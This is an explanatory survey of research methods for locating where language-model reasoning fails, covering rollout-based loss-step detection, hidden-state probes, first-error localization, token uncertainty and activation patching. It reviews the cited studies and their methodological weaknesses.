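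To check whether longer reasoning explains the improvement, the tester can require a single number as the answer and confirm that the model wrote nothing else, either in its visible response or in any hidden reasoning that the provider reports. If the spaced version still does better, the tester can compare it with the unspaced word followed by the same number of spaces. If the advantage remains and the model is open-weight, the tester can remove the spaces and supply the original word as one-letter tokens. If the model also does better with these tokens, with the text unchanged and no written reasoning, that is good evidence that the division into tokens contributed to the error.

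## Finding the step at which the reasoning fails

If re-encoding the input makes no difference, the failure may well have begun later, in reasoning that can run to dozens of steps. The next task is to find the step where the reasoning went wrong. Researchers mean three different things by that, and findings that seem to conflict are often about different ones.

A short example separates them. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Memorization in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning One Token at a Time*, reproduce a model's solution to a problem about a hunter, Rick, who killed 10 wolves and 15 cougars last night. Today he killed three fewer cougars than last night, and three times as many wolves as cougars. The question asks for the total. The model's working amounts to this:

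1. Last night: 10 + 15 = 25 animals
2. Wolves today: 3 × 3 = 9
3. Cougars today: 15 − 3 = 12
4. Today: 9 + 12 = 21 animals
5. Total: 25 + 21 = 46 animals

The correct figures are 36 wolves today and 73 animals in all.

- The first invalid step is line 2. The model needed the number of cougars to work out the number of wolves, and it had not yet calculated it.
- The error becomes plainly visible at line 3. A careful reader could object to line 2 at once, but only when 12 cougars stand beside 9 wolves does the working contradict the problem. A checker that tested only the arithmetic would accept all five lines.
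- The loss step is the step after which the model has almost no chance of reaching the right answer. Nobody can read it off the text. After line 3 the model might notice the contradiction and go back, and if it did so half of the time, line 2 would have been wrong but not fatal.

The first invalid step is the best candidate for the origin of the error if correcting it would have changed the answer. The loss step matters for deciding how much of the chain a repair can keep.

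### Measuring whether a trace can still succeed

To find the loss step, a researcher can stop a trace at some point and let the model continue from there many times. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) did this in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* with two Qwen3 reasoning models, of 4 and 8 billion parameters. Each model attempted 35,854 hard mathematics problems, usually four times per problem, and produced 144,000 traces. The smaller model reached a wrong answer in 28,699 of its traces, and the larger model in 24,871.

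The researchers split each wrong trace at its blank lines and merged the pieces into steps of at least 400 tokens. They then had the model write eight new continuations, or rollouts, from the prefix ending at a given step. The share that reached the right answer estimates the prefix's value, V_t, the probability that a continuation from step t succeeds. They did this at step 0 (the problem with no reasoning yet), at steps 1 and 2, and at every second step after that. They evaluated some prefixes, many of them close to the loss step, again with 16 rollouts.

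A low value at one step does not show that the trace is beyond saving. The model may be partway through an unpromising approach that it later abandons, or all eight rollouts may have failed by chance. Subhnil and colleagues therefore look ahead along the trace. The best reachable value at step t is the highest value there or at any later step, up to the last step T:

V*_t = max(V_t, V_{t+1}, …, V_T)

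The loss step is the first step at which V*_t is 0.1 or less. A trace therefore counts as lost if one rollout in 16 succeeds (0.0625), but not if one in eight does (0.125).

Here is an invented trace, with a rollout rate at every step for simplicity:

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout rate | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.625 | 0.0625 | 0 | 0 |
| Best reachable value | 0.75 | 0.625 | 0.625 | 0.0625 | 0 | 0 |

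The rate dips at step 1, but the highest remaining rate is still 0.625 because the model does better from step 2. At step 3 the highest remaining rate falls to 0.0625, which is below the threshold, so the model loses its chance of recovery there. Two earlier methods would choose step 4 instead. One treats a prefix as failed only when no rollout succeeds, and the other picks the first step with the lowest estimated value. On the real traces, the lowest-value rule picked the loss step only 15% of the time for the smaller model and 13% for the larger one.

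The best reachable value also sorts wrong traces into three types:

- In a capability gap, it is already 0.1 or less at step 0. This was the largest group, with 56% of the smaller model's wrong traces and 53% of the larger model's.
- In a partway failure, it starts above 0.1 and falls to the threshold later. Subhnil and colleagues call such a trace a PIT. These made up about 39% and 38%.
- In a near miss, it stays above 0.1 to the end, although the trace itself gave a wrong answer. The remaining 5% and 9% were of this type.

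The invented trace is a partway failure. If the last rate were 0.25 instead of 0, the trace would be a near miss, because the model could still have reached the right answer from the final step. If every rate were 0.0625, the trace would show a capability gap.

The types matter because they call for different responses. Another attempt may well solve a near miss, and returning to an earlier step may well fix a partway failure, but neither is likely to help with a capability gap. The names overstate the evidence, though. "Capability gap" means only that hardly any continuation of one trace succeeded. Each rollout also had to finish within 4,096 tokens, while the original traces could use about 16,000, so a problem that needs a long solution might look like a capability gap even if the model can solve it. Similarly, a "near miss" may have had only one success in eight at its last prefix.

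The small number of rollouts also makes the labels noisy. If continuations from a prefix succeed 20% of the time, eight independent continuations will all fail about 17% of the time. Labels from 8 rollouts agreed with a deeper round of sampling 64% of the time, and labels from 16 rollouts agreed 75% of the time. The researchers also made a second, smaller collection for the 4-billion-parameter model, with half as many rollouts per prefix. Of the 815 partway failures in it that were also in the main collection, 84 were labelled differently in the main collection, 76 of them as capability gaps.

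### Predicting the loss step from activations

Rollouts are expensive, so Subhnil and colleagues tested whether probes could find the loss step from the model's hidden states. They compared the probes with a rule that uses nothing but the length of the trace. For a trace of L steps, it predicts

loss step = round(f × (L − 1))

where f is a single number fitted on other problems. With f = 0.75 and 21 steps, the rule always predicts step 15. A prediction counts as a hit if it is within two steps of the labelled one, here anywhere from 13 to 17.

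| Test | Probe | Length rule |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters, probe trained on the loss step, 2,289 traces | 46.3% | 46.9% |
| 4 billion parameters, same design, 818 traces from the second collection | 42.9% | 44.6% |
| 8 billion parameters, probe trained on rollout rates | 42.9% | 50.3% |

The first row gives the better of two versions of the probe. In ten training runs, five for each version, the probe never beat the length rule, even though it used thousands of activation values for every step and the rule used only the number of steps. The differences at 4 billion parameters are small enough to be due to chance.

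The one exception was the average of the five probes of the better version, which beat the rule by 2.6 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 0.2 to 5.0. The average of the other five was ahead by 1.7 points, but its interval included zero. The activations therefore probably contain some information about the loss step that length does not. On roughly a third of the traces, either a single probe or the rule came within two steps of the loss step, but not both. Each succeeded in about half of those cases, so a method that used both might do better than either.

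Two problems limit what we can conclude from the single probes' failure. The researchers stored token positions incorrectly, so the probes read each step's activations somewhat too early. For about half of the traces, the reading meant for the final step came from an earlier one, and nobody has rerun the tests with corrected positions. The labels are also noisy, which Subhnil and colleagues think matters more. If the labelled step is often wrong by several steps, even a perfect probe would score well below 100%, and nobody knows the highest possible score.

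They also simulated a rollout-based search that uses less compute. It checks every second step, then narrows the interval in which the best reachable value first falls to the threshold. The search came within two steps of the labelled loss step in 80.4% of cases, using an average of 6.6 prefixes per trace. This result isn't comparable with the probes' scores, because the search used the same rollout results that had produced the labels.

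The probes were not much better at identifying the type of failure. One probe, trained to predict whether the final answer would be correct, gave at least a 50% chance of being right to 81% of the larger model's partway failures, 80% of its capability gaps and 47% of its near misses. Partway failures and capability gaps therefore fooled it far more often than near misses did. Another probe, trained partly on rollout rates, read the same activations and ranked partway failures below near misses instead of above them. The two probes differed in several aspects of their design, so the labels may not be the only reason. Either way, a low or high confidence score cannot show which type of failure a trace is. (What such correctness probes can show in general is a matter for the discussion of hidden states.)

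### Early errors and late losses

In the partway failures, the loss step came late. Its median position was 70% of the way through the trace for the smaller model and 75% for the larger one. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning*, report what looks like the opposite: over 85% of failures begin in the first 30% of the trace. The two studies measured different events in different sets of traces:

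| | Zhu and colleagues | Subhnil and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Event | An invalid segment follows a valid one | The best reachable value first falls to 0.1 or less |
| How they identified it | Gemini 3 Pro judged each segment, with human checks | Rollouts from the same model |
| Model | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Qwen3, 4 and 8 billion parameters |
| Problems | AMC and AIME competitions | DeepMath-103K and MATH, harder levels |
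| Traces behind the figure | Failed traces | Only traces that began as recoverable and became unrecoverable |

The two definitions mark different events, which could account for much of the gap. Suppose a model makes a sign error at step 2 of 12. Its chance of success falls from 0.75 to 0.40, but not to zero, because it sometimes catches such mistakes. At step 6 it checks its work and misses the error, and the chance falls to 0.20. At step 9 it builds the final formula on the wrong sign, and the chance falls to zero. The first definition places the start of the failure at step 2, 17% of the way through, and the second places it at step 9, 75% of the way through. If the model never caught such errors, both definitions would pick the same step.

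Subhnil and colleagues found some evidence of gradual decline. The best reachable value was usually already low just before the loss step, although in some traces it stayed above 0.25 until then. The loss step is therefore often the last stage of a longer decline, which an earlier error could have started. They did not label invalid steps, so they could not check whether one had.

The choice of traces also affects the results. The late median excludes capability gaps, which made up more than half of all wrong traces. Counting them as lost at step 0 would make the median loss step over all wrong traces 0. Zhu and colleagues included such traces. When a model has little chance of solving a problem, its first invalid segment may well come early and add to their early peak. When they resampled from the last valid segment before the error, more than 20% of the failed traces produced at least one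 correct answer. For the others, the model may have had little chance even before the segment that the judge marked as invalid.

Trace length also affects the comparison. Failed traces in Zhu and colleagues' study were much longer than successful ones, and most of the extra text came after the error. An error in segment 12 is 30% of the way through a 40-segment solution, but only 10% of the way through one that runs to 120 segments. Errors therefore appear concentrated near the start partly because models keep writing after they make them. Model size might also contribute, since a model with 1.5 billion parameters may be worse at catching its own mistakes than the larger Qwen3 models.

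So both figures can be correct, but nobody has applied both definitions to the same traces. Doing so would measure how long after the first error the loss step comes, which is the interval in which the model can still catch its mistake.

Zhu and colleagues found that the text after an early error is often locally coherent but stays consistent with the mistaken premise, so an early error can affect the rest of the trace. In 43.5% of the traces, their judge found only one invalid segment. But in traces that start out recoverable, the loss steps come late, which implies that a bad opening seldom causes the failure on its own. In a capability gap, the opening also explains little of the failure, because the model had almost no measured chance of success before it wrote anything.

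Rollouts could measure the harm more directly as V_0 − V_1, the probability of success before the first step minus the probability after it. In the invented trace this is 0.75 − 0.50 = 0.25, or two rollouts out of eight. The standard error is about 0.23, so the difference could easily be due to chance. With 100 rollouts at each point, the standard error would be about 0.07, and the same difference would be convincing. To show that a particular flaw caused the harm, one would also need to correct only that flaw in the step and sample again.

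### Errors that surface later than they arise

A person or program checking a solution from top to bottom normally stops at the first step it rejects. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* that this step may only expose an earlier error. The faulty block of reasoning (one or more steps) may have seemed plausible given what came before it, with a conflict appearing only when the model built on it.

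The PRO method has another language model check whether each block of a solution follows from the problem and the preceding text, and whether it provides a valid basis for the next block. If a block passes the first check but fails the second, PRO splits that part of the solution into smaller pieces and checks again. The earliest remaining inconsistency marks where the error first appears. PRO then lists up to five blocks where the error might have started, rewrites each in turn, and tests whether the rewritten block fits the surrounding text. Finally, the model chooses the most likely source.

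Wang and colleagues compared PRO with GoV, which checks each block only against what comes before it. The clearest result comes from sums in number triangles, a task in which each result depends on earlier ones and the chain gets longer as the size N increases. With Llama 3.3 70B as the checker, the scores were:

| N | GoV | PRO |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.4% | 98.4% |
| 4 | 90.6% | 94.1% |
| 6 | 72.3% | 79.8% |
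| 8 | 46.6% | 56.5% |

PRO's advantage grows with the length of the chain. This is consistent with errors in longer chains affecting more steps before they become visible, but checking in one direction may also be harder in longer solutions for other reasons.

The results on ordinary solutions are less impressive. ProcessBench is a collection of mathematical solutions in which people have marked the first error. On 400 of these, PRO located the first error more often than GoV with three of four checking models, by 1.0 to 5.8 percentage points, and equally often with the fourth. The gains were larger on medical reasoning with deliberately inserted errors, from 8.4 to 14.7 points. But PRO also raised more false alarms there, and its accuracy on correct solutions was 8 to 11 points lower than GoV's with three of the four models. Some of its gain may come from reporting errors more readily.

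An experiment with parts of PRO switched off gives indirect evidence that errors surface late. Qwen2.5-32B found the first error in 68.1% of the faulty ProcessBench solutions with PRO's final stage, which works back from the visible inconsistency to a possible source, and in 44.9% without it. So the block that first looked inconsistent was often not the one that people had marked. Some of those inconsistencies may have been false alarms, so the result doesn't establish how often errors surface late. PRO's rewriting test also doesn't fully test where an error began. It checks whether a rewritten block fits the text around it, but the model that wrote the solution does not continue from the new block, so the test doesn't show whether the change would have corrected the answer.

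### Uncertainty while the model writes

Rollouts and repeated checking both multiply the computation needed for an answer. It takes less computation to use the probabilities that the model assigns to possible next tokens as evidence, and some providers return these with the text. Thoria, Jafari and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Fail*, used these probabilities to distinguish two ways of failing. A committed failure occurs when the model settles early on a wrong path, whereas in persistent uncertainty it never settles, and signs of trouble accumulate to the end.

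They trained a simple classifier to predict failure from measures such as entropy and the gap between the two most likely tokens. They first gave it these measures from only the opening of each trace, from 128 up to 2,048 tokens, and then from the whole trace up to the answer. They scored it by PR-AUC, which is higher when the classifier catches more failures with fewer false alarms. Random guessing gives a PR-AUC equal to the failure rate. If the classifier scored better on an opening than on the whole trace, they called the failures "committed" and the best-scoring opening the "commitment point". Otherwise they called the failures "persistent".

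Of 23 combinations of model and question set (a few split by difficulty), failures were committed in 14 and persistent in 9. GPT-OSS-20B showed both patterns, with persistent failures on school-level mathematics and committed failures on harder mathematics. In the committed cases, the opening portion's average advantage was only 0.013 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Thoria and colleagues note that the difference was positive in all 14 committed cases, which was guaranteed because a case needed a positive difference to be labeled committed. They also chose the best of several opening portions for each case, which tends to inflate the difference. The labels apply to a whole set of traces, so a commitment point of 512 tokens means that the first 512 tokens predict failure best across that set. It cannot show where any one trace went wrong. The curve might peak there because the model has committed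 itself, or because later text adds noise to the averages.

Token probabilities can still supplement repeated sampling. Thoria and colleagues had three models answer each of 198 graduate-level science questions 15 times. Disagreement among the answers predicted failure much better than the token probabilities did, with a PR-AUC of about 0.78 against 0.42. Using both raised the PR-AUC by a further 0.026 to 0.045, but there were too few questions to rule out chance as the cause of this gain. In principle, the probabilities should help most with committed failures, where a model may give the same wrong answer every time.

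### Steps that depend on tiny changes

Entropy can also help identify particular steps. Zhu and colleagues found that, on average, it rises sharply in the segment where an error begins. But this average pattern is unreliable for locating the error in a single trace, because entropy can also be high at harmless choices of wording.

*Uncertainty Localization in LLM Reasoning via Embedding Perturbations* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a puzzle in which football players swap positions. Llama wrote that Claire was "now left midfielder" when she should have been right midfielder, and it had given "left" a probability of 0.773. A few lines later, it began a sentence with "At", which had a probability of only 0.252 because "After" and "Now" were also likely. A search for improbable tokens would flag the harmless "At" rather than the mistaken "left".

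The researchers then added a little random noise to the embeddings of all the tokens and recalculated the probabilities. The probability of "At" barely moved, from 0.252 to 0.248. That of "left" fell to 0.696, while "right" rose from 0.222 to 0.295. They score each token by how much its log-probability varies over 20 such trials:

score(x_t) = Var[log P(x_t | perturbed embeddings of the preceding tokens)]

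A second, adversarial version replaces the noise with a calculated change. It finds the direction in which a small change to the embeddings most reduces the probability of the whole response, moves every embedding slightly in that direction, and scores each token by the drop in its log-probability. It took 0.28 seconds to score a response that had taken 12.79 seconds to write.

To test the scores, Wen and colleagues treated each sentence as a step and collected 300 faulty mathematics responses from each of three models. GPT-5.6 marked the first wrong step, and people who checked 180 of its labels on mathematics and logic agreed with 93.9%. The table shows how often that step was among the 10% or 20% of steps with the highest scores:

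| Signal | Llama-3.1-8B, top 10% / 20% | Qwen-2.5-7B, top 10% / 20% | Mistral-7B, top 10% / 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy, highest in the step | 20% / 34% | 23% / 41% | 14% / 24% |
| Noise in the model's weights (TokUR) | 27% / 48% | 26% / 45% | 28% / 44% |
| Random noise in the embeddings | 40% / 54% | 33% / 50% | 31% / 50% |
| Adversarial change to the embeddings | 45% / 59% | 35% / 52% | 34% / 50% |

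Flagging 10% or 20% of the steps at random would find about 10% or 20% of first errors, so entropy was little better than chance for Mistral. The adversarial version was clearly better, but even when it flagged 20% of the steps, it missed the first error in 41% to 50% of the responses. On graduate-level science questions, flagging the top 10% of steps found 32% of first errors with the newer GPT-OSS-20B and 36% with the newer Qwen3.5-27B.

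These results are consistent with the failure of Subhnil and colleagues' probes, because the target here is the first invalid step rather than the loss step. But the comparison doesn't include a rule based on position. If first errors cluster in one part of a response, always flagging that part might also do well. The length rule's success is a reason to check this.

Sensitive steps are places where the model could easily have gone wrong, whether or not it did. Wen and colleagues also studied responses in which every step was correct, but other attempts at the same question often gave different answers. They regenerated each flagged sentence ten times and had GPT-5.6 check the results. Among the top 10% of steps flagged by the adversarial version, the riskiest one in each of Llama's mathematics responses went wrong 31% of the time on average, compared with 23% for entropy.

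The method needs access to a model's embeddings, and the adversarial version also needs its gradients, so it works only on models with open weights. It was also much worse than repeated sampling at finding false claims in biographies. A model can be consistently wrong about a fact it never learned, and a small disturbance may not reveal the error.

### Wrong tokens that follow familiar phrases

After finding the faulty step, researchers can ask why the model chose the wrong token there. Li, Chen and colleagues, who reproduced the hunting problem, looked for an answer in the training text of OLMo 2 13B. They used this model because its developers had published that text, which lets researchers count how often words occur together.

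The STIM method takes the model's 20 most likely tokens at a given point and measures how closely their ranking by probability matches their ranking by frequency in the training text, using a rank correlation from −1 to 1. For the local score, frequency means how often each token follows the words just before it. For the mid-range and long-range scores, it means how often the token occurs with influential words from earlier in the response and from the prompt, respectively. In one example, a model counting fruit in a list wrongly wrote that a fruit was "appearing 5 times". The local score was 0.81, compared with 0.24 for mid-range and 0.03 for long-range, because "appearing 5" is a common phrase in the training text.

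Li and colleagues (2025) took 200 wrong answers for each of four tasks, with a familiar and an unusual version of each task. An automatic step checker identified the first faulty step, and GPT-4o identified the wrong tokens in it. The local score was the highest of the three scores for 67% of the wrong tokens in ordinary word problems, and for 44% to 67% across all tasks and versions.

The paper attributes these errors to local memorization, but the figures do not establish that cause. One of the three scores is always highest, even if all of them are low, so each source would lead about a third of the time if there were no real difference between them. A common phrase can also be correct. On familiar problems, correct steps had higher memorization scores than faulty ones, and this reversed only on unusual problems, such as those with numbers in base 2.

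The highest of the three scores is better than chance at locating the wrong token within a faulty step. The token with the top score was wrong in 29% of cases, compared with 13% for a random choice, and the top three included a wrong token in 57% of cases, compared with 38%. To test whether a familiar phrase caused a particular error, one could reword the text just before the error, for instance by replacing "appearing" with a less common synonym, and let the model continue. If the model then counted correctly much more often than with the original wording, the phrase would be a plausible cause of the error.

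## Finding the layer and component by comparing activations

Even when the faulty step is known, the part of the network that produced it may not be. With an open-weight model, a researcher can narrow this down by comparing a run that goes wrong with a nearly identical run that goes right. The procedure has five steps:

1. Build a matched pair of inputs that differ in one respect, so that the model answers one correctly and the other wrongly.
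2. Run both and use the logit lens to see at which layer their predictions part.
3. Patch activations from the correct run into the failing run, layer by layer, and record which patches bring back the right answer.
4. Switch off attention or MLP outputs in the failing run, one at a time, to see which of them contributed to the wrong answer. This is called ablation.
5. Build a repair from the findings and try it on problems that played no part in the diagnosis.

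The logit lens only suggests where to look. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that the lens's readings are correlational, and that middle layers may store information in a format quite different from the one the output layer decodes. Patching and ablation change activations during the run, so they can support causal claims.

### Choosing the pair

The difference between the two prompts determines what patching can find. Heimersheim and Nanda use the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model should complete with "Rome". Patching from "The Louvre is in" shows where the model handles the landmark, while patching from an Italian version shows where it represents the language. For the same reason, patching between two word problems that differ only in a character's name cannot reveal a fault in multiplication that affects both runs equally.

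Some researchers add random noise to the embeddings of the key words instead of using a second prompt. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared this with swapping in similar words, such as "Colosseum" for "Eiffel Tower". They used 145 pairs of factual prompts and patched the MLPs of GPT-2 XL, usually five neighbouring layers at a time. With noise, the effect peaked clearly around layer 16, as if the model recalled facts there, but the peak was barely visible with swapped words. Across the different numbers of layers they patched, the peak was two to five times higher with noise. Patching neighbouring layers together also gave a sharper peak than adding up their separate effects, so the apparent importance of layer 16 depended both on using noise and on patching layers together.

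Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise puts the network into states that ordinary text never produces. They found some evidence for this in GPT-2 Small, using sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to". One attention head in the first layer normally helps by detecting that "John" appears twice. With noise, the head largely lost this attention pattern, and it scored as harmful on two of the three measures they used. They recommend swapping in similar words with the same number of tokens instead of adding noise. In some arithmetic tasks with GPT-J, though, swapping words gave a more concentrated result than noise did.

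### Word problems with changed names and numbers

Han, Rizk and Santosh (2026), in *Fragile Reasoning*, carried out the first four steps on three models and then tried several repairs. They made a second version of each of 677 problems from GSM8K. In 341 they replaced the characters' names, and in 336 they changed the format of the numbers, for example from "$5" to "5 dollars" or from "60%" to "60 percent". Neither change affects the correct answer. They used greedy decoding, so random sampling could not account for a different result. A flip is a pair in which the model solved the original but not the new version.

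| | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flips, all pairs | 45.1% | 33.5% | 28.8% |
| Flips, new names | 27.3% | 23.5% | 18.2% |
| Flips, new number format | 63.1% | 43.8% | 39.6% |
| Mean first divergence, flipped pairs | layer 9.1 | layer 13.0 | layer 17.2 |
| Mean first divergence, other pairs | layer 11.6 | layer 14.7 | layer 19.5 |
| Flips that patching reversed | 3 of 60 | 43 of 60 | 0 of 60 |

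The flip rates are high for such small changes, but they count only answers that went from right to wrong. New wording can also turn a wrong answer into a right one. Han and colleagues don't report those cases or the models' accuracy on the original problems, so the net loss of accuracy is unknown.

The first divergence is the earliest layer at which the logit lens gives different top tokens for the two versions. It occurred about two layers earlier in flipped pairs than in the others. Since the other pairs also diverged, a divergence is not in itself a fault. The layer of first divergence predicted flips only weakly, with AUROCs from 0.54 to 0.61.

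Han and colleagues also measured whether the two runs kept moving apart. At each layer they calculated the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures the difference between two sets of probabilities. Their Cascading Amplification Index (CAI) is the share of later layers at which this difference grows:

CAI = (layers at which the difference grows) / (all layers after the first divergence)

In Mistral, the index averaged 0.616 for flipped pairs and 0.545 for stable ones. It predicted flips with an AUROC of 0.679 in Mistral, 0.593 in Llama and 0.560 in Qwen. Some of this association holds by definition, because a flipped pair ends with two different answers, so its predictions must differ by the last layer.

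Divergence at layers 9 to 17 does not rule out a mechanical error, although in Busigin and Pinter's tests, Llama 2-7B had by layer 6 mostly assembled even words split into six pieces. Han and colleagues analysed only the position of the answer, not the positions of the changed names and numbers. A badly assembled number could take many layers to affect the prediction at the answer.

The position causes another difficulty because the prompt told the models to solve the problem and then give the answer after a marker. By the time a model reaches the marker, its working may already contain the wrong result, which it only has to copy. Finding where the error began would require comparing the runs at the token where the working first went wrong.

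The layer where activations first diverge is also different from the layer where the model settles on its answer. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) reports that models settle on their final token after at least 85% of their layers, and slightly later when the token is wrong. In a 32-layer model, 85% would be about layer 27.

### Checking the patching result

For the patching test, Han and colleagues took the first 60 flips from each model. One layer at a time, they copied hidden states from the original problem into the other version at the positions where the two differed. They conclude that Llama's failures pass through a narrow bottleneck, where a patch can stop them, while Mistral's and Qwen's spread along many routes.

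If the two prompts have the same number of tokens, one can check this test by patching every changed position at the input layer, before any processing. The network then has exactly the original input, so greedy decoding must give the original, correct answer. Recovery should be 60 out of 60 in any model, however widely it spreads information. One layer later, recovery should still be high, because the other positions have had only one layer to pick up information from the changed words. A result of 0 out of 60 is therefore hard to explain as a property of the network.

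More likely, the positions in the two prompts did not line up. "$5" puts the currency before the number, while "5 dollars" puts it after. A new name may also have more tokens than the old one, which shifts everything that follows. The same position then holds different words in the two prompts, so copying activations by position overwrites one word's activations with another's. Han and colleagues do not explain how they matched positions in prompts of different lengths. Their three models have different tokenizers, so misalignment may have affected some models more than others.

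Other details of the method could have had a similar effect. The patches may have started above the input layer or left out some of the changed words. Wrong working from the failing run may also have stayed in the context. In any of these cases, the result of 0 out of 60 would be due to the method rather than to Qwen.

To settle this, one could use only pairs of equal length, confirm that patching the input layer restores every answer, and then patch each later layer in turn. Recovery should fall as information about the changed words reaches other positions. The three models could then be compared fairly by the layer at which recovery falls.

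The ablation results add to the doubt. Setting a single MLP output to zero restored the right answer in 29 of Qwen's 60 cases, and zeroing a single attention output did so in 24. It would be strange if removing part of the network helped this often while supplying the correct run's activations never did. However, a case counted as restored if ablation worked at any of Qwen's 28 layers, and on average it worked at only about two. Some of these answers may have been so borderline that almost any disturbance would have changed them. Ablating the same parts in runs with correct answers would show how often a disturbance makes a right answer wrong.

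Counting only complete recoveries also hides partial ones. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend the logit difference, which is the score of the right answer minus the score of the wrong one, before the model converts scores to probabilities. If only two answers are possible, raising this difference from −3 to −1 raises the probability of the right answer from 5% to 27%. Raising it from −1 to 1 raises the probability from 27% to 73%. The patch contributes 2 both times, but only the second change would count as a recovery. (The difference can also rise because a patch has damaged the wrong answer without helping the right one, so it is worth checking both scores.)

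### Localized, distributed and entangled failures

Han and colleagues sort failures into three types by how many of them each intervention reverses:

- **Localized:** patching reverses more than half.
- **Distributed:** patching reverses fewer than a tenth, and ablating attention reverses more than ablating MLPs.
- **Entangled:** patching reverses fewer than a tenth, and ablating MLPs reverses more than ablating attention.

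On these criteria, Llama's failures are localized, Mistral's are distributed and Qwen's are entangled. The types therefore describe whole models and cannot classify a single wrong answer. For instance, patching failed on 17 of Llama's 60 flips, but these still count as localized. The difference between distributed and entangled is also small. Ablating attention reversed 27 flips in Mistral and 24 in Qwen, while ablating MLPs reversed 21 in Mistral and 29 in Qwen.

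If the types are useful, localized failures should be the easiest to repair. Han and colleagues tried two repairs on all three models. One was to add a steering vector to the hidden states, which is a fixed correction equal to the average difference between the states for the original and the changed problems. The other was to retrain a few layers that their diagnosis had picked out, such as layers 3 to 5 in Llama.

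| Model | Type | Flips reversed by steering | Flips reversed by retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Localized | 27 of 222 (12.2%) | 25 of 222 (11.3%) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Entangled | 14 of 195 (7.2%) | 14 of 195 (7.2%) |
| Mistral-7B | Distributed | 16 of 305 (5.2%) | 15 of 305 (4.9%) |

Another repair edited the weights of an MLP in Qwen directly. It reduced the number of correct answers by two over 180 problems and mostly produced malformed text.

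Llama comes first, as predicted, but with three models that would happen by chance one time in three. Its lead over Qwen is also small enough to be due to chance. Han and colleagues mention no separate set of problems for testing the repairs, and the totals for Mistral and Qwen match the number of flips in the whole collection. The steering vectors may therefore have been tested on the same problems that produced them. It would help to test a random vector of the same size as a control, and to count the correct answers that each repair makes wrong.

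For Llama, patching reversed 72% of the flips in the sample, but the best repair reversed only 12%. A patch supplies the exact activations from a correct run on the same problem. A repair in real use doesn't have them, and producing them is much harder than finding a layer where they would help.

### Facts the model lacks and facts it fails to select

An earlier study classified individual errors instead of whole models. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Model Non-Factual Hallucinations*, built on the theory that models recall a fact in two steps. MLPs in the lower layers first gather information about the subject, and attention in the upper layers then selects the detail that answers the question. For a question about which country Paris is in, the lower layers might bring up France, the Seine and the Louvre, and the upper layers would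 select France.

The researchers gave three models of 6 to 7 billion parameters about 80,000 factual sentences to complete. For each wrong answer, they applied the logit lens to the MLP outputs at the subject's last token. If the right answer did not rank in the top 1% of the vocabulary at any layer, they attributed the error to the first step and called it an enrichment failure. Otherwise, the model had apparently found the answer but not selected it, which they called an extraction failure.

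| Model | Enrichment failures | Extraction failures |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 30.2% | 69.8% |
| GPT-J-6B | 67.3% | 32.7% |

An enrichment failure is not always a mechanical error. The early layers may have assembled the subject's name correctly, but the model may never have learned the fact.

Yu and colleagues then used patching to test the distinction between enrichment and extraction failures. They added noise to the subject's embeddings, kept the cases where the noise made the model prefer the right answer, and traced the effect of individual activations. Lower-layer MLPs had the largest effect on enrichment failures, and upper-layer attention had the largest effect on extraction failures. This supports the distinction, but the test relies on the kind of noise that Zhang and Nanda found could distort patching results.

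Enrichment and extraction failures also differed in ways that did not depend on the logit lens. In extraction failures, the subject was more closely associated with the wrong answer than with the right one. Noise also corrected extraction failures more easily. The wrong answer remained in 45% of their noise samples, compared with 86% for enrichment failures. Yu and colleagues add that the models were less certain in enrichment failures, but they report slightly lower average entropy for enrichment (4.54) than for extraction (4.76), which suggests the opposite.

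Their repair trained the lower MLPs to promote the right answer and the upper attention layers to select it over the wrong one. On rephrased versions of questions that Llama-2 had got wrong, the repaired model reached 47.6% accuracy, compared with 41.8% after ordinary fine-tuning. It also kept 95.5% of the originally correct answers, compared with 82.3%. But the training applied both corrections to every error, so the result does not show that knowing an error's type helps in choosing a repair.

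A few months later, *Look Within, Why LLMs Hallucinate* (2024) reported tests that disabled the attention layers in one part of the network at a time. The first and last layers seemed most likely to convey false statements, while the middle layers seemed to hold factual knowledge. This agrees with Yu and colleagues about attention near the end of the network. The tests changed only attention, so they did not test the claim by Yu and colleagues about the lower MLPs.

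The main weakness of Yu and colleagues' division is its reliance on the logit lens, which they acknowledge is only approximate, particularly in early layers. If a lower layer holds the right answer in a form the lens cannot decode, an extraction failure will look like missing knowledge. This could partly explain GPT-J's large share of enrichment failures. Repeating the classification with a tuned lens, which learns a separate translation for each layer, would be a reasonable check.

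### When the layer of the patch changes the answer

Patching the same information at different layers can lead to opposite conclusions. In *Schrödinger's CoT*, a manuscript submitted to a conference, Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026) had the reasoning model GPT-OSS-20B add pairs of three-digit numbers. For 111 + 435, the working adds 400 to get 511, then 30 to get 541, then 5 to get 546. The researchers changed 511 to 611 at the start of the second sum and checked whether the model then wrote 641, which would mean it had used the altered number.

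Changing the number in the written text led the model to use the altered number in only 21.1% of problems. Patching the number's activation instead, with the text unchanged, showed that this line of working had more influence than the text edit suggested. In layers 5 to 19, the model mostly used the altered number, whereas patches in earlier or later layers mostly left the original result in place.

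Kang and colleagues think that the early layers detect that the altered number doesn't fit, and that later layers then attend less to it. A patch in the middle layers comes too late for this detection but early enough to affect the sum. To test the idea, they recorded attention patterns from 20 other problems with correct working and imposed them on the altered problems. The model then used the altered number 73.3% of the time. It did so only 14.7% of the time when the attention patterns came from problems whose working had also been altered. The model's attention therefore changes in response to the alteration, which explains much of the result.

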